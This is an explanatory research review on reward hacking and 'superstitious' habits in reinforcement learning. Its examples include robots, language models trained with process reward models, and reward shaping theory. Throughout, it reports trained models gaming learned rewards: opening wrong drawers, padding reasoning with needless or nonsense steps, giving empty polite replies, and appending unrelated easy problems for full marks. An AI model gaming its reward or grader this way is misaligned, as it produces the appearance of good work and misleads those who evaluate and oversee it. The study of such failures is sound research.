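A faulty reward can be harder to notice when the robot improves at its task. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, asked a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts. In another 14.1 per cent it failed and pulled the upper drawer further open instead. The researchers continued the training with several rewards. One was a score from Robometer, a vision-language reward model, and another was the simulator's own measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The changes, in percentage points, were:

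| Reward used in training | Success | Failure with upper drawer opened | Upper drawer opened in any attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, one score at the end | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| Robometer, progress scored at every step | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| Simulator's measure (true reward) | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |
| Robometer, after putting other drawers back | +14.1 | +1.9 | +4.7 |

The last row is unusually direct evidence that the learned reward caused the behaviour. After each attempt, the researchers returned the drawers that the instruction did not name to their original positions, made new images of the scene and scored those with Robometer. The robot could then earn no reward by moving the upper drawer, and the extra failures almost disappeared. Making new images without moving the drawers back did not have this effect.

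Robometer passed the usual accuracy check, ranking a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time. But it ranked a random success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. *Robometer* (2026) presents examples in which the score stayed low when a robot smoothly carried out the wrong instruction, but the score evidently did not stay low when the robot chose the wrong drawer.

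Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. The best policy under such a penalty satisfies

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 over all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every attempt had the average score of its group, a β of 0.5 would raise successes from 17 to 30 per cent and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 per cent. Both grow at the expense of the attempts in which little happened. The wrong drawer doesn't have to score higher than the right one, only higher than the average attempt.

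The effect also carried over to a physical robot. With 120 trials per condition, wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8.3 per cent of trials before the extra training, 24.2 per cent after training on Robometer and 10.0 per cent after training on the true reward.

A robot that opens the wrong drawer and fails the task has simply made an error, but one that opens both the correct drawer and the upper one shows something like a superstition in the broad sense. Subtracting the failures from all attempts in which the upper drawer opened isolates these cases. They rose by 4.8 points with Robometer's final score, but also by 3.4 points with the true reward. Most of the increase therefore probably came from clumsiness in a robot that was opening more drawers, and little from the faulty score.

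A second task, stacking one of two cubes on a block, shows how a rewarded habit can look like skill. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one particular position, whether it was the target or the decoy. Training raised wrong stacks from 20 to 69 per cent when the decoy was in that position. When the target was there, wrong stacks fell to zero and success rose above 80 per cent, although the same irrelevant position preference was helping to guide the training.

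In both tasks the starting policy already made the mistake some of the time, and the learned reward determined how common it became. The prior repertoire and the learned reward therefore each explain part of the behaviour.

### Whether this is superstition at all

One can reasonably object that these are cases of reward hacking and that calling them superstition only confuses matters. The spinning arm exploited a loophole in its reward, which fits the definition of reward hacking in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). By contrast, Skinner's birds gained nothing by turning, and the agent in *Superstition in the Network* lost points by walking to its corner. In the strict sense, superstitious behaviour leaves the learned reward unchanged, so the objection is right by definition about any behaviour that raises it.

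The broad sense is still useful because it points to a coincidence in the reward model's data. Joint speed happened to accompany success in the recordings, so the network rewarded it, much as Skinner thought food had strengthened whatever his birds happened to be doing. But this coincidence is harder to correct than the one Skinner described. Turning made no difference to a bird's chance of food, so a learner that responded to contingency would have ignored it. In the invented data on the shaking arm, people prefer 88 per cent of the clips with a shake and 12 per cent of those without, a difference of 76 points. A learner that measured contingency perfectly would still reward the shake, and only clips in which the arm shakes without gripping, or grips without shaking, could correct it.

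The experiments give strong evidence that faulty learned rewards cause useless or harmful behaviour. They give much less evidence that these rewards cause harmless habits in agents that still complete the task, like the arm that shakes and then boxes its cup. One reason may be that dense rewards add up, so an agent that earns something from a habit at every step tends to repeat it more and more until it stops completing the task. Another possible reason is that researchers mostly count successes, so in nearly all of these experiments an arm that shook before every grasp and still boxed every cup would have received a perfect score.

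## Rewards for reasoning steps in language models

Useless habits are easier to see in language models than in robots because a model writes out its reasoning, so the steps can be counted. If a solution takes 39 steps where 19 would do, the padding is visible even when the final answer is right. Process reward models, which score each reasoning step, have led to such padding in several experiments. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that these models are often good at choosing among finished solutions, but that their advantage in training is "less clear".

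### How step scores reach the policy

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, labelled steps automatically by having a model finish each solution eight times from every step. They counted a step as correct if any of the eight attempts reached the right answer, rather than using the fraction that did as the label. This test is generous, because a step from which attempts succeed 30 per cent of the time has a 94 per cent chance of being counted as correct.

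The reward model gives each step a score r. Training minimises −log r for steps labelled correct and −log(1 − r) for the others, so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 on a correct step and 2.30 on an incorrect one. A step can be labelled correct even if the solution doesn't need it.

During reinforcement learning, the policy writes a solution and the reward model scores each step. Gao and colleagues added these scores to the reward for a right answer. Leaving out a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, a solution with K steps earns

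R = α(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) + wC

where C is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. They set α to 1 and w to 5. Six needless steps that score 0.9 each therefore earn 5.4, which is more than the reward for getting the answer right.

### One sum, two solutions

Suppose the question is 14 × 3 + 8. A short solution multiplies 14 by 3 to get 42, adds 8 to get 50, and gives 50 as the answer. A padded solution adds three steps that restate the question, note that multiplication comes first, and repeat that the product is 42. Suppose the original three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and each padding step scores 0.98 because an obvious remark is hard to get wrong.

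| How the scores are combined | Three steps | Padded to six |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.60 | 5.54 |
| Mean | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If a solution's reward is the sum of its step scores, any extra step with a positive score increases it. If the reward is the mean, only steps that score above the solution's average increase it, so three padding steps at 0.5 would reduce the mean to 0.68. If the reward is the minimum, an added step never increases it, because the new score either leaves the lowest score unchanged or replaces it with a lower one. A model can still increase the minimum by leaving out a difficult step or breaking it into easier ones.

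### Nonsense steps and two remedies

Gao and colleagues showed that adding step scores to the reward for right answers can make a model much less accurate. Their starting model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, solved 24.9 per cent of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. Rewarding only right answers raised this to 30.6 per cent. When they added the step scores, accuracy fell to 11.2 per cent after one pass through the training data.

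The solutions filled up with short steps that contributed nothing, and later with steps of a single word or emoji. In one example, the reward model scored the step "ready" at 0.12 and the step "nothing" at 0.13. Both scores were low, but each still added to the solution's total reward, which was 146.42.

The habit itself clearly raised the reward. Gao and colleagues also lengthened correct solutions by hand, repeating a step or adding nonsense at the end, and the summed reward rose steeply. This is the suppression test in reverse, since it adds the habit and leaves the rest of the solution unchanged. Because the habit also ruined the model's accuracy, it is better described as reward hacking than as superstition.

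Their first remedy, Clip, replaces each score r with

min(r − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. With η at 0.9, both solutions to 14 × 3 + 8 get −0.1, all of it from the step that scored 0.8. The padding earns nothing, and a step like "nothing" would cost the model 0.77.

The second remedy, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The later steps' scores cancel in the sum, so the solution earns only its first step's score plus the reward for a right answer. In the example, a padded solution that opens by restating the question would earn 0.98 instead of 0.90, but further padding would add nothing.

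| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.9% |
| Right answers only | 30.6% |
| Right answers and summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Right answers and Clip | 30.3% |
| Right answers and Delta | 30.7% |
| Right answers, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

Both remedies prevented the collapse but added little to the gains from rewarding correct answers alone. The largest improvement was 0.9 points when the model always chose the most likely word, and slightly over 1 point when it sampled its answers at random.

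Simpler remedies were less reliable. Gao and colleagues found that subtracting a fixed penalty for each step, or adjusting the reward for length, could still favour repetitive solutions over correct ones. For example, with a penalty of 0.1, a padding step that scores 0.98 would still receive a reward of 0.88.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes the same habit, in which models "farm" partial credit by repeating early steps already known to be correct. The paper penalises this by deducting 0.3 from a solution that repeats itself, but only if the solution doesn't reach the exact answer. A model that repeats itself but still answers correctly keeps its full reward, so the penalty doesn't discourage the harmless version of the habit.

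### Planning without solving

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trace much of the trouble to summing scores, which credits each step of a solution with its own score and all the scores after it. Their reward model can give negative scores. They give an example from training, a failed nine-step solution in which the first three steps plan the work and the other six carry it out.

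| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solving, first error) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
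| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

With summed rewards, the update makes all three planning steps more likely and all six solving steps less likely, including the fourth, which was correct. After enough updates like this one, the model plans but never solves the problem. The reward reinforces planning directly, because planning steps score well and are unlikely to contain errors.

PURE, the method of Cheng and colleagues, uses the minimum step score instead. Every step of the failed solution then becomes less likely, and the first wrong step gets the largest reduction. To fit this into existing software, they multiply each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), which is largest for the lowest scores, and add up the results. The total gets closer to the minimum as T gets smaller.

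With the training value of T = 0.1, the short solution to 14 × 3 + 8 would get 0.84 and the padded one 0.87. The approximation therefore still rewards padding slightly, and a hundred padding steps would raise the total to 0.97.

When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. With the minimum score, it stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best saved model averaged 49.3 per cent on five maths benchmarks, compared with 48.3 per cent for training on right answers alone. Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3 per cent, but nearly all of that gain came from AMC23, and the average over the other four benchmarks rose by only 0.6 points.

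Other useless behaviour persisted after the change. In every run that relied on the reward model alone, the policy eventually began to give irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or no reply at all. In the run with the best results, this happened at step 270, when the learned reward rose while the share of right answers fell sharply. The reward model rewarded these replies because it scores each step from the text up to that point, so its score can't reflect that nothing will follow, and a polite phrase contains no mathematical error.

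In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on hard competition problems using only step scores. Its reward rose above 0.9 while its accuracy stayed below 4 per cent. They attribute about 43 per cent of the gain in reward to style. One of the two reward models encouraged elaborate but faulty reasoning. The other, whose step scores they combined by taking the minimum, encouraged very short text that avoided errors by having almost no content.

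Cheng and colleagues also saw a model put its whole solution into one very long step. This happened because they subtracted a baseline, the average step score of the other solutions, once for every step. The learning algorithm therefore in effect penalised each step, even though the reward model did not favour single-step solutions. For example, if the baseline is 0.2 and a solution's weighted scores add up to 0.8, the first step gets a credit of 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 0 when the solution has four steps, but 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 when it has only one.

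The late collapse is the best candidate for accidental reinforcement. It occurred in a run that combined rewards for right answers with step scores at double their usual weight. For 360 updates, the model's wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than its right ones, which did no harm. At update 361, some highly repetitive answers passed the check for correctness and earned the full reward. By update 365, the model was repeating itself so much that its accuracy and rewards fell sharply.

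The answer check rewarded correct answers, and the repetition was reinforced along with them, much like the shake before a successful grasp. But two things weaken this explanation. Cheng and colleagues withheld the reward from correct answers that were repetitive, but this did little good because the model shifted to kinds of repetition that their detector missed. The approximate minimum may also itself have rewarded long runs of safe steps, as the hundred padding steps suggest. Rerunning the last few updates without step scores would help separate the two causes.

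### From 19 steps to 39

In *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), the reward model is a language model that writes a judgement of each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. Its training labels are majority votes over 16 checks of each step by another model, so the method needs no answer key.

Rahman and colleagues tried several ways of turning these judgements into a reward. One of them combined the verdict with the mean:

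reward = 0.4 × (steps judged correct / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

where the verdict is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. The solutions grew steadily longer. One problem asks for all number bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97, and for the sum of those bases. After 80 updates the model solved it in 19 steps, and after 270 updates it took 39. Both solutions reached the right answer, 70. The longer one spent nine steps on conversions that the shorter one had done in two.

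The extra steps probably didn't increase the reward on this problem. If the reward model judged all 19 steps of the shorter solution correct, their mean score was already 1. The longer solution mistakenly lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16 before discarding it, so a strict judge would have passed only 38 of its 39 steps and reduced the reward slightly.

Padding a solution with extra steps raises its reward when the solution contains an error that the model can't avoid. One bad step in 20 gives a mean step score of 0.95, and one in 40 gives 0.975. This raises the reward by only 0.01, but GRPO can magnify the difference. Suppose the model writes 16 wrong solutions to a hard problem, eight with 20 steps and eight with 40, each containing one bad step. Their rewards are 0.38 and 0.39. GRPO rescales these to −1 and +1, the same values it would assign if eight of the solutions were wrong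 and eight were right.

The model has no advance signal of which problems it will get wrong, so a habit that increases reward on those can spread to the ones it gets right. Padding therefore increased reward over training as a whole, even if the 20 extra steps in this solution added none. An engineer who removed those steps and saw no change in reward might wrongly conclude that the habit was superstitious in the strict sense. Testing for that requires comparing rewards with and without padding across many problems, including ones the model gets wrong.

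Two other reward schemes pushed the number of steps in opposite directions. The first updated only the correct steps of above-average solutions and the incorrect steps of below-average ones. Without an extra penalty on steps, solutions kept getting longer, because the reward model caught few of the errors in very long ones. The second divided each step's reward by the number of steps, so the model put everything into a single step. The reward directly encouraged both habits. In an early version without formatting rules, the model also learned to add an unrelated problem that it could solve, for which the reward model gave it full marks.

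Across all six maths benchmarks, the most successful scheme used the verdict alone. It averaged 47.4 per cent, compared with 43.9 per cent for training on known right answers, and it was also ahead on all six when the researchers averaged over 16 attempts per problem. The reward model still examined every step, but the policy got no extra reward for having more of them. Giving the policy one score at the end removes the direct incentive to pad, but it means giving up the dense reward.

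### Paying only for the work before the first error

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a learned step reward can improve training without increasing the number of steps. It uses the process reward model only to find the first error in a wrong solution. Text before the error gets a credit of 0.5, text after it gets 0, and all of a correct solution gets 1. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average from these credits.

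In its simplest form, this reward also produced padding. The model could split a large faulty step into many small ones, most of them correct, so that more of its text came before the first error. Liu and colleagues show an algebra problem that a model trained this way solved in 26 numbered steps, while a model trained with their improved reward solved it in four. As in *ScalePRM*, the habit increased the reward in failed solutions and then appeared in successful ones too, where the credit was 1 however many steps there were.

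This is probably the closest match in language models to the arm that shakes its wrist but still boxes its cups. The padding model averaged 34.4 per cent on eight benchmarks, slightly better than the 33.7 per cent of a model trained on right answers alone, so it had picked up a needless habit without becoming worse at its task. The habit is superstitious only in the broad sense, because padding increased the learned reward.

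The improved version gives no reward for the last part of the correct text before the error, over a length equal to that of the question. Small steps added just before the error then mostly fall in this unrewarded text. The number of steps stayed stable and average accuracy rose to 35.4 per cent, so splitting the reasoning into smaller steps does not seem to have been helping the model reason.

The improved reward also beat rewarding right answers alone with two other models, by 38.0 to 36.6 per cent and by 44.8 to 42.9. Part of the gain came from a separate change, no longer dividing by the group's standard deviation. When Liu and colleagues made that change to the ordinary method as well, the advantage shrank from 1.7 to 1.4 points for the first model and from 1.4 to 1.0 for the second. Adding the mean step score to the reward for right answers did worse than rewarding right answers alone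 on all three models.

Other recent methods also avoid rewarding every correct statement. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures the model's confidence in the right answer after each step and credits a step only if it raises that confidence above its previous peak, so a step that repeats what the model has already worked out gets no credit. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a cruder reward, a written rule that gives 3 points for at least three lines of reasoning. The trained model wrote six lines on average, and its correct answers had more lines than its incorrect ones (6.5 against 5.5) and a larger share of lines containing arithmetic. This is evidence against simple padding, and the rule did not reward lines beyond the third anyway.

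Step rewards can also help agents that analyse data. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), such agents scored higher with step rewards than with outcome rewards alone, and their choices stayed more varied during training. However, higher accuracy doesn't rule out padding, as the 26-step solution shows.

A change in the number of steps may have a cause other than the step reward. *ExpRL* (2026) reports that after training with process rewards, a model that used to divide its answers under several headings often used one heading or none, which resembles the collapse into a single step in *ScalePRM*. *ExpRL* concludes that the main cause was a length limit rather than the process reward, because the headings mostly survived when the researchers trained a Qwen3-4B model with process rewards and no length limit.

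## Whether a better form of shaping reward prevents it

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent received a bonus for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage from their paper quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). The agent earned the bonus on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

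The circling was reward hacking, because it increased the reward. One remedy is to penalise the agent for moving away as much as it is rewarded for moving closer. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives the general form of this remedy and proves that it leaves the best policies unchanged. However, learned rewards often violate the proof's conditions, and the remedy does not prevent habits that do not affect the agent's total reward.

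### Charging for the way back

The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the true reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The potential can be any function of the state, good or bad.

Klassen illustrates this with a bicycle on a row of four positions that leads to a goal. Each move has a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal raises the reward for a step forward to 2, while a step back still gives -1. Going forward and back therefore gives a total of 1 each time, so without discounting the agent gets more reward by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If the four positions instead have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still adds 3, but a step back now subtracts 3. The round trip then totals -2,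 the same as with no bonus.

The same cancellation works over a whole episode. For three steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

because Φ₁ and Φ₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the general case. An episode of N steps gains γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) in total. If the last state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and nothing the agent does can change where it started.

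With discounting, it is slightly less obvious that a loop gains nothing. Suppose the robot arm's shake moves the gripper from a position with a potential of 0.5 to one with 0.6 and back again, and γ is 0.99. The first movement earns 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.094 and the second earns 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.105, so the shake loses about 0.01 after discounting. But the arm must still lose the potential of 0.5 by the end of the episode, and the shake delays that loss by two steps, which reduces its discounted value by the same 0.01. The discounted shaping rewards add up to −0.5 whether or not the arm shakes.

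Researchers often state the result in terms of Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Shaping changes it to

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Every action available in a state loses the same amount of value, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. Klassen notes that this holds for any policy, not just the best one, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal too.

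Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward that isn't potential-based may lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) explain that for any such reward, there is some environment in which it misleads the agent. It may still be harmless in the environment at hand. Grześ notes that someone who knows how actions lead to states could design other harmless bonuses, such as one with the same expected value for every action in every state. Only the potential-based form is safe without such knowledge. Skalse and colleagues characterise all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies in a given task.

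### A habit that costs nothing

The formula for Q′ also shows why this kind of shaping can't remove a superstition in the strict sense. Suppose the arm succeeds nine times in ten whether it shakes or holds still, and γ is 1. Both actions have a value of 0.9, which becomes 0.6 after shaping if the potential of the state is 0.3. No potential can make their values differ, because the formula subtracts the same number from each.

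Shaping doesn't increase a small loss in value either. With γ at 0.99, a five-step shake reduces the value from 0.9 to about 0.856, a difference of 0.044 both before and after shaping.

This is because the theorem is meant to preserve the set of optimal policies, and that set includes the ones that shake. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explicitly requires that every action that was optimal without the added reward remain optimal with it.

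A designer who wants to rid an agent of a habit that doesn't lower its reward therefore has to change which policies are best. Robot engineers often do this by penalizing effort. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run, using a reward that included small penalties for motor torque and for abrupt changes in the commands to the joints. Such penalties would make holding still slightly better than shaking, but they would also discourage some useful movement, so the designer has to decide how heavily to weight smoothness.

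### Starting values and early habits

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that shaping of this kind amounts to a choice of starting values. The proof is for Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

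Wiewiora compared two learners. One receives shaping rewards, and the other receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates for each state s. After the same step, the first learner's error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The second learner's estimates already contain the potentials, so its error is

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

which is the same number. The two learners therefore make identical changes throughout training. Their estimates always differ by Φ(s), but this is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect which action looks best. Nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions depend only on such differences, and under those rules the two learners behave identically.

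An agent's initial value estimates don't affect where an ideal learner ends up, but they strongly affect what it tries first. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this using the true value of each state under the best policy, which should be the perfect potential. The shaped reward is then zero for every optimal action and negative for every other. An agent crossing a 25 by 25 grid failed to settle on a good route within 100,000 steps when its estimates all started at −1 or all at 1. When they started at zero, it learned fast, although its performance took much longer to become stable.

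With low starting values, the agent can settle on whatever it happens to try first. Suppose all estimates start at −1, γ is 0.9, and the agent moves each estimate halfway to its target. It tries a slightly wasteful action with a shaped reward of −0.05. The target is −0.05 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.95, so the estimate rises from −1 to −0.975. The wasteful action now has a higher estimate than the best action, which the agent hasn't tried and which is still at −1. The agent keeps repeating the wasteful action until a random exploratory move reveals the better one. This is close to Skinner's loop, and it happens even with an ideal shaping reward.

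To address the problem, Müller and Kudenko add a constant to the potential of every state except those that end an episode, chosen to offset the starting values. This works less well when episodes are short, because the constant then produces a large reward or penalty on the last step.

In REINFORCE, the potential acts as a baseline. The shaping rewards from step k to the end add up to −Φ(sₖ), so each action receives credit of Gₖ − Φ(sₖ) instead of Gₖ. A potential close to the state's real value reduces chance drift, as a good baseline does, while one far below that value increases it.

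The sign of the potential can matter at first. Designers often set the potential to minus the distance to the target. If the gripper is half a metre from the cup, the potential is −0.5, and a step that leaves the distance unchanged earns 0.99 × (−0.5) + 0.5 = 0.005. A five-step shake therefore earns about 0.025. The arm loses the same amount later, but until its value estimates reflect that loss, an algorithm that gives credit only to recent actions may reinforce the shake.

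### Learned scores as potentials

The theorem concerns a shaping reward added to a true reward, but many agents trained on learned rewards have no other reward. If designers used a learned score only as the potential Φ, with no other reward, every episode from the same starting state would earn −Φ(s₀), so all policies would be equally good. If they used the learned score directly as the reward, adding a potential-based term would not change which policy is optimal under that score, so the spinning arm in Tien and colleagues' experiments would still have done best by spinning.

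The form is more useful when designers have a learned progress score and can also check the final result, such as whether the cup is in the box. They can use the score as the potential and the check as the true reward. If the score rises for no good reason during a shake, it must fall again before the end, so its errors cancel, however large they are. (Gao and colleagues' Delta remedy for reasoning steps relies on a similar cancellation.) But this works only if the designers get several details right.

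The potential has to be zero wherever an episode stops, including when a time limit cuts it short. Grześ shows why with two possible end states. The first has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no true reward but a potential of 1,000. Entering the first is worth 100 + 10γ and entering the second is worth 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the second whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. A learned score won't automatically be zero when an episode stops. In the example from *RoboReward*, a robot got the maximum score while still holding the toy above the towel. If that score counted as the potential when time ran out, the robot would keep the reward for hovering, whereas setting the potential to zero would cancel that reward at the last step.

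**A score that changes during training.** Reward models often keep learning alongside the agent. Cancellation still works if the agent gives up exactly the potential it received earlier. Suppose the model scores a state at 0.5 when the arm enters it, and an update lowers the score to 0.4 before the arm leaves. If the software subtracts the new score, the arm keeps 0.1 that it should have lost. If it stores and subtracts the old score, nothing is left over. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) credit Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with the proof that a time-varying potential is safe. Devlin and Kudenko also showed that Wiewiora's equivalence with starting values no longer holds when the potential varies.

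**Scores that depend on actions.** A model may score what the agent does as well as the state it reaches. The amount subtracted from Q is then Φ(s, a), which can differ between shaking and holding still, so the agent has to add it back before comparing actions. A method from 2015 turned arbitrary advice into a potential of this kind and learned it during training. Its inventors believed that starting the potential at zero made the correction unnecessary. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) proved in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that this is wrong, because the bias depends on the current potential, not the initial one. They gave an agent on a grid of four squares a bonus for moving away from the goal. With the 2015 method, it never learned the best route, even when they made it explore more. With the proper correction, it learned the route, but good advice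 then slowed it down.

Behboudian and colleagues propose a simpler method called PIES, which lets advice influence the agent's choices at first and gradually reduces that influence to zero. In their tests, it sped up learning when the advice was good and still led to the best policy when the advice was bad. Once the influence is gone, though, the agent has no incentive to drop a habit that the advice encouraged if the habit doesn't reduce its reward.

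Jeon and colleagues found that training was unstable when they included the discount factor γ in the shaping formula, so they set it to 1 there while the agent itself discounted at 0.99. They acknowledge that this technically gives up the guarantee, and the effect can be large. Suppose an arm reaches a score of 0.8 at once, holds it for 100 steps and then loses it. It gains 0.8 at the start, but the loss at the end is discounted to 0.8 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.29, so it keeps about 0.51 for doing nothing useful. This is the incentive to stall that *Robo-Dopamine* warns about.

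### When training stops short

A guarantee about the best policy may have little bearing on the policy an agent actually learns. Jeon and colleagues make this point about robots, whose training rarely reaches the optimum in a reasonable time. They did ten training runs each with a basic reward, with ordinary shaping terms added to it, and with those terms added in potential-based form. The potential-based version learned only marginally faster. Its main advantage was that the results depended much less on how heavily the shaping terms were weighted.

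Forbes, Wang and colleagues tested several ways of modifying a reward bonus so that it preserves the optimal policies. They used *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are very rare, and gave the agent the bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. None of the older methods did better than the unmodified bonus, which is not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. One of them withholds a compensating penalty until the last step, when it has to be large enough to offset discounting. With γ at 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, the penalty is about 23,000 times the accumulated bonus. Agents trained this way never scored a point. PIES did well at first, then got rapidly worse as its bonus approached zero halfway through training.

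Their own method, ADOPS, changes the bonus only when the bonus would otherwise alter which actions look best according to the agent's current value estimates. All three versions of ADOPS averaged more points than the plain bonus, although the difference was statistically significant for only one. The proof that ADOPS preserves the optimal policies assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that training settles on a policy that no small change would improve. ADOPS also preserves ties between actions.

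### The agent that kept dropping its metal

An agent may also repeat a behaviour that is no longer rewarded. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) trained agents in small grid worlds, including one where the task was to combine wood and metal into an axe. Completing the task earned a reward of 100. In one version, an agent also earned 1 for picking up a material, but only the first time. The agent in their example picked up the metal, then repeatedly dropped it and picked it up again. It still hadn't made an axe when its 100 steps ran out, whereas an agent trained without this bonus, in a world that made the task easier at first, finished in 15 steps.

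The bicycle agent earned reward on every circle, but this agent should have earned nothing after the first pickup. Co-Reyes and colleagues also list, as part of this reward, a penalty of 100 for dropping a material. If that penalty applied here, each pickup and drop lost the agent far more than it could gain. A potential would charge the agent as much for the drop as it gave for the pickup, which could hardly have discouraged the habit more than the penalty did.

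The agent may have been unable to tell a first pickup from a later one. It saw only the squares around it and what it was carrying, so a rewarded pickup and an unrewarded one could look identical. The reward for the first could then raise the agent's estimate of the value of every pickup. This would be accidental reinforcement, made possible by a reward that depended on information the agent lacked. Showing the agent whether the bonus was still available would test this explanation. But Co-Reyes and colleagues show only one such episode and attribute it to the bias that shaping introduces. Unlike the arm's harmless shake, the habit also prevented the agent from completing the task.

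### Redistributing the final reward

Another approach is to improve how the algorithm divides a true reward among the steps before it. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues introduced RUDDER, the best-known method of return redistribution, in 2019. It rewards each step by the change in a network's prediction of the final return. A correction at the end makes the redistributed rewards add up to the return the agent actually earned.

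Each episode's total reward is unchanged, so without discounting, every policy keeps its expected return and the optimal policies stay the same. The predicted return serves as a potential. If the predictions are also correct, the expected sum of later rewards is zero after every step, so the agent can judge an action by its immediate reward alone. The arm's shake then receives no reward and the grip receives its full share immediately, which removes most of the opportunity for actions to be reinforced by coincidence.

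A faulty predictor weakens this second benefit. If it wrongly raises its estimate of the arm's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.4 during a shake, the rewards for the shake, the grip and the move to the box are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. Without a shake, the grip and the move earn 0.5 and 0.2. Both add up to 0.7, so an algorithm that uses the whole return does not favour the shake. An algorithm that uses only the immediate reward, as the method is supposed to allow, will reinforce it.

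Later versions give up some of the guarantee to make learning easier. Randomized return decomposition (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2022) trains a network so that its rewards for a random sample of steps, scaled up, predict the total for the episode. Like Christiano and colleagues' preference model, it learns from totals, so it can assign part of the reward for a grip to the shake that usually comes before it. Align-RUDDER (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2022) lines up a few successful demonstrations and rewards an agent for following the sequence of events they share. Its agent occasionally mined a diamond in the game *Minecraft*. If all the demonstrators had the same useless habit, the method could reward it as if it were necessary.

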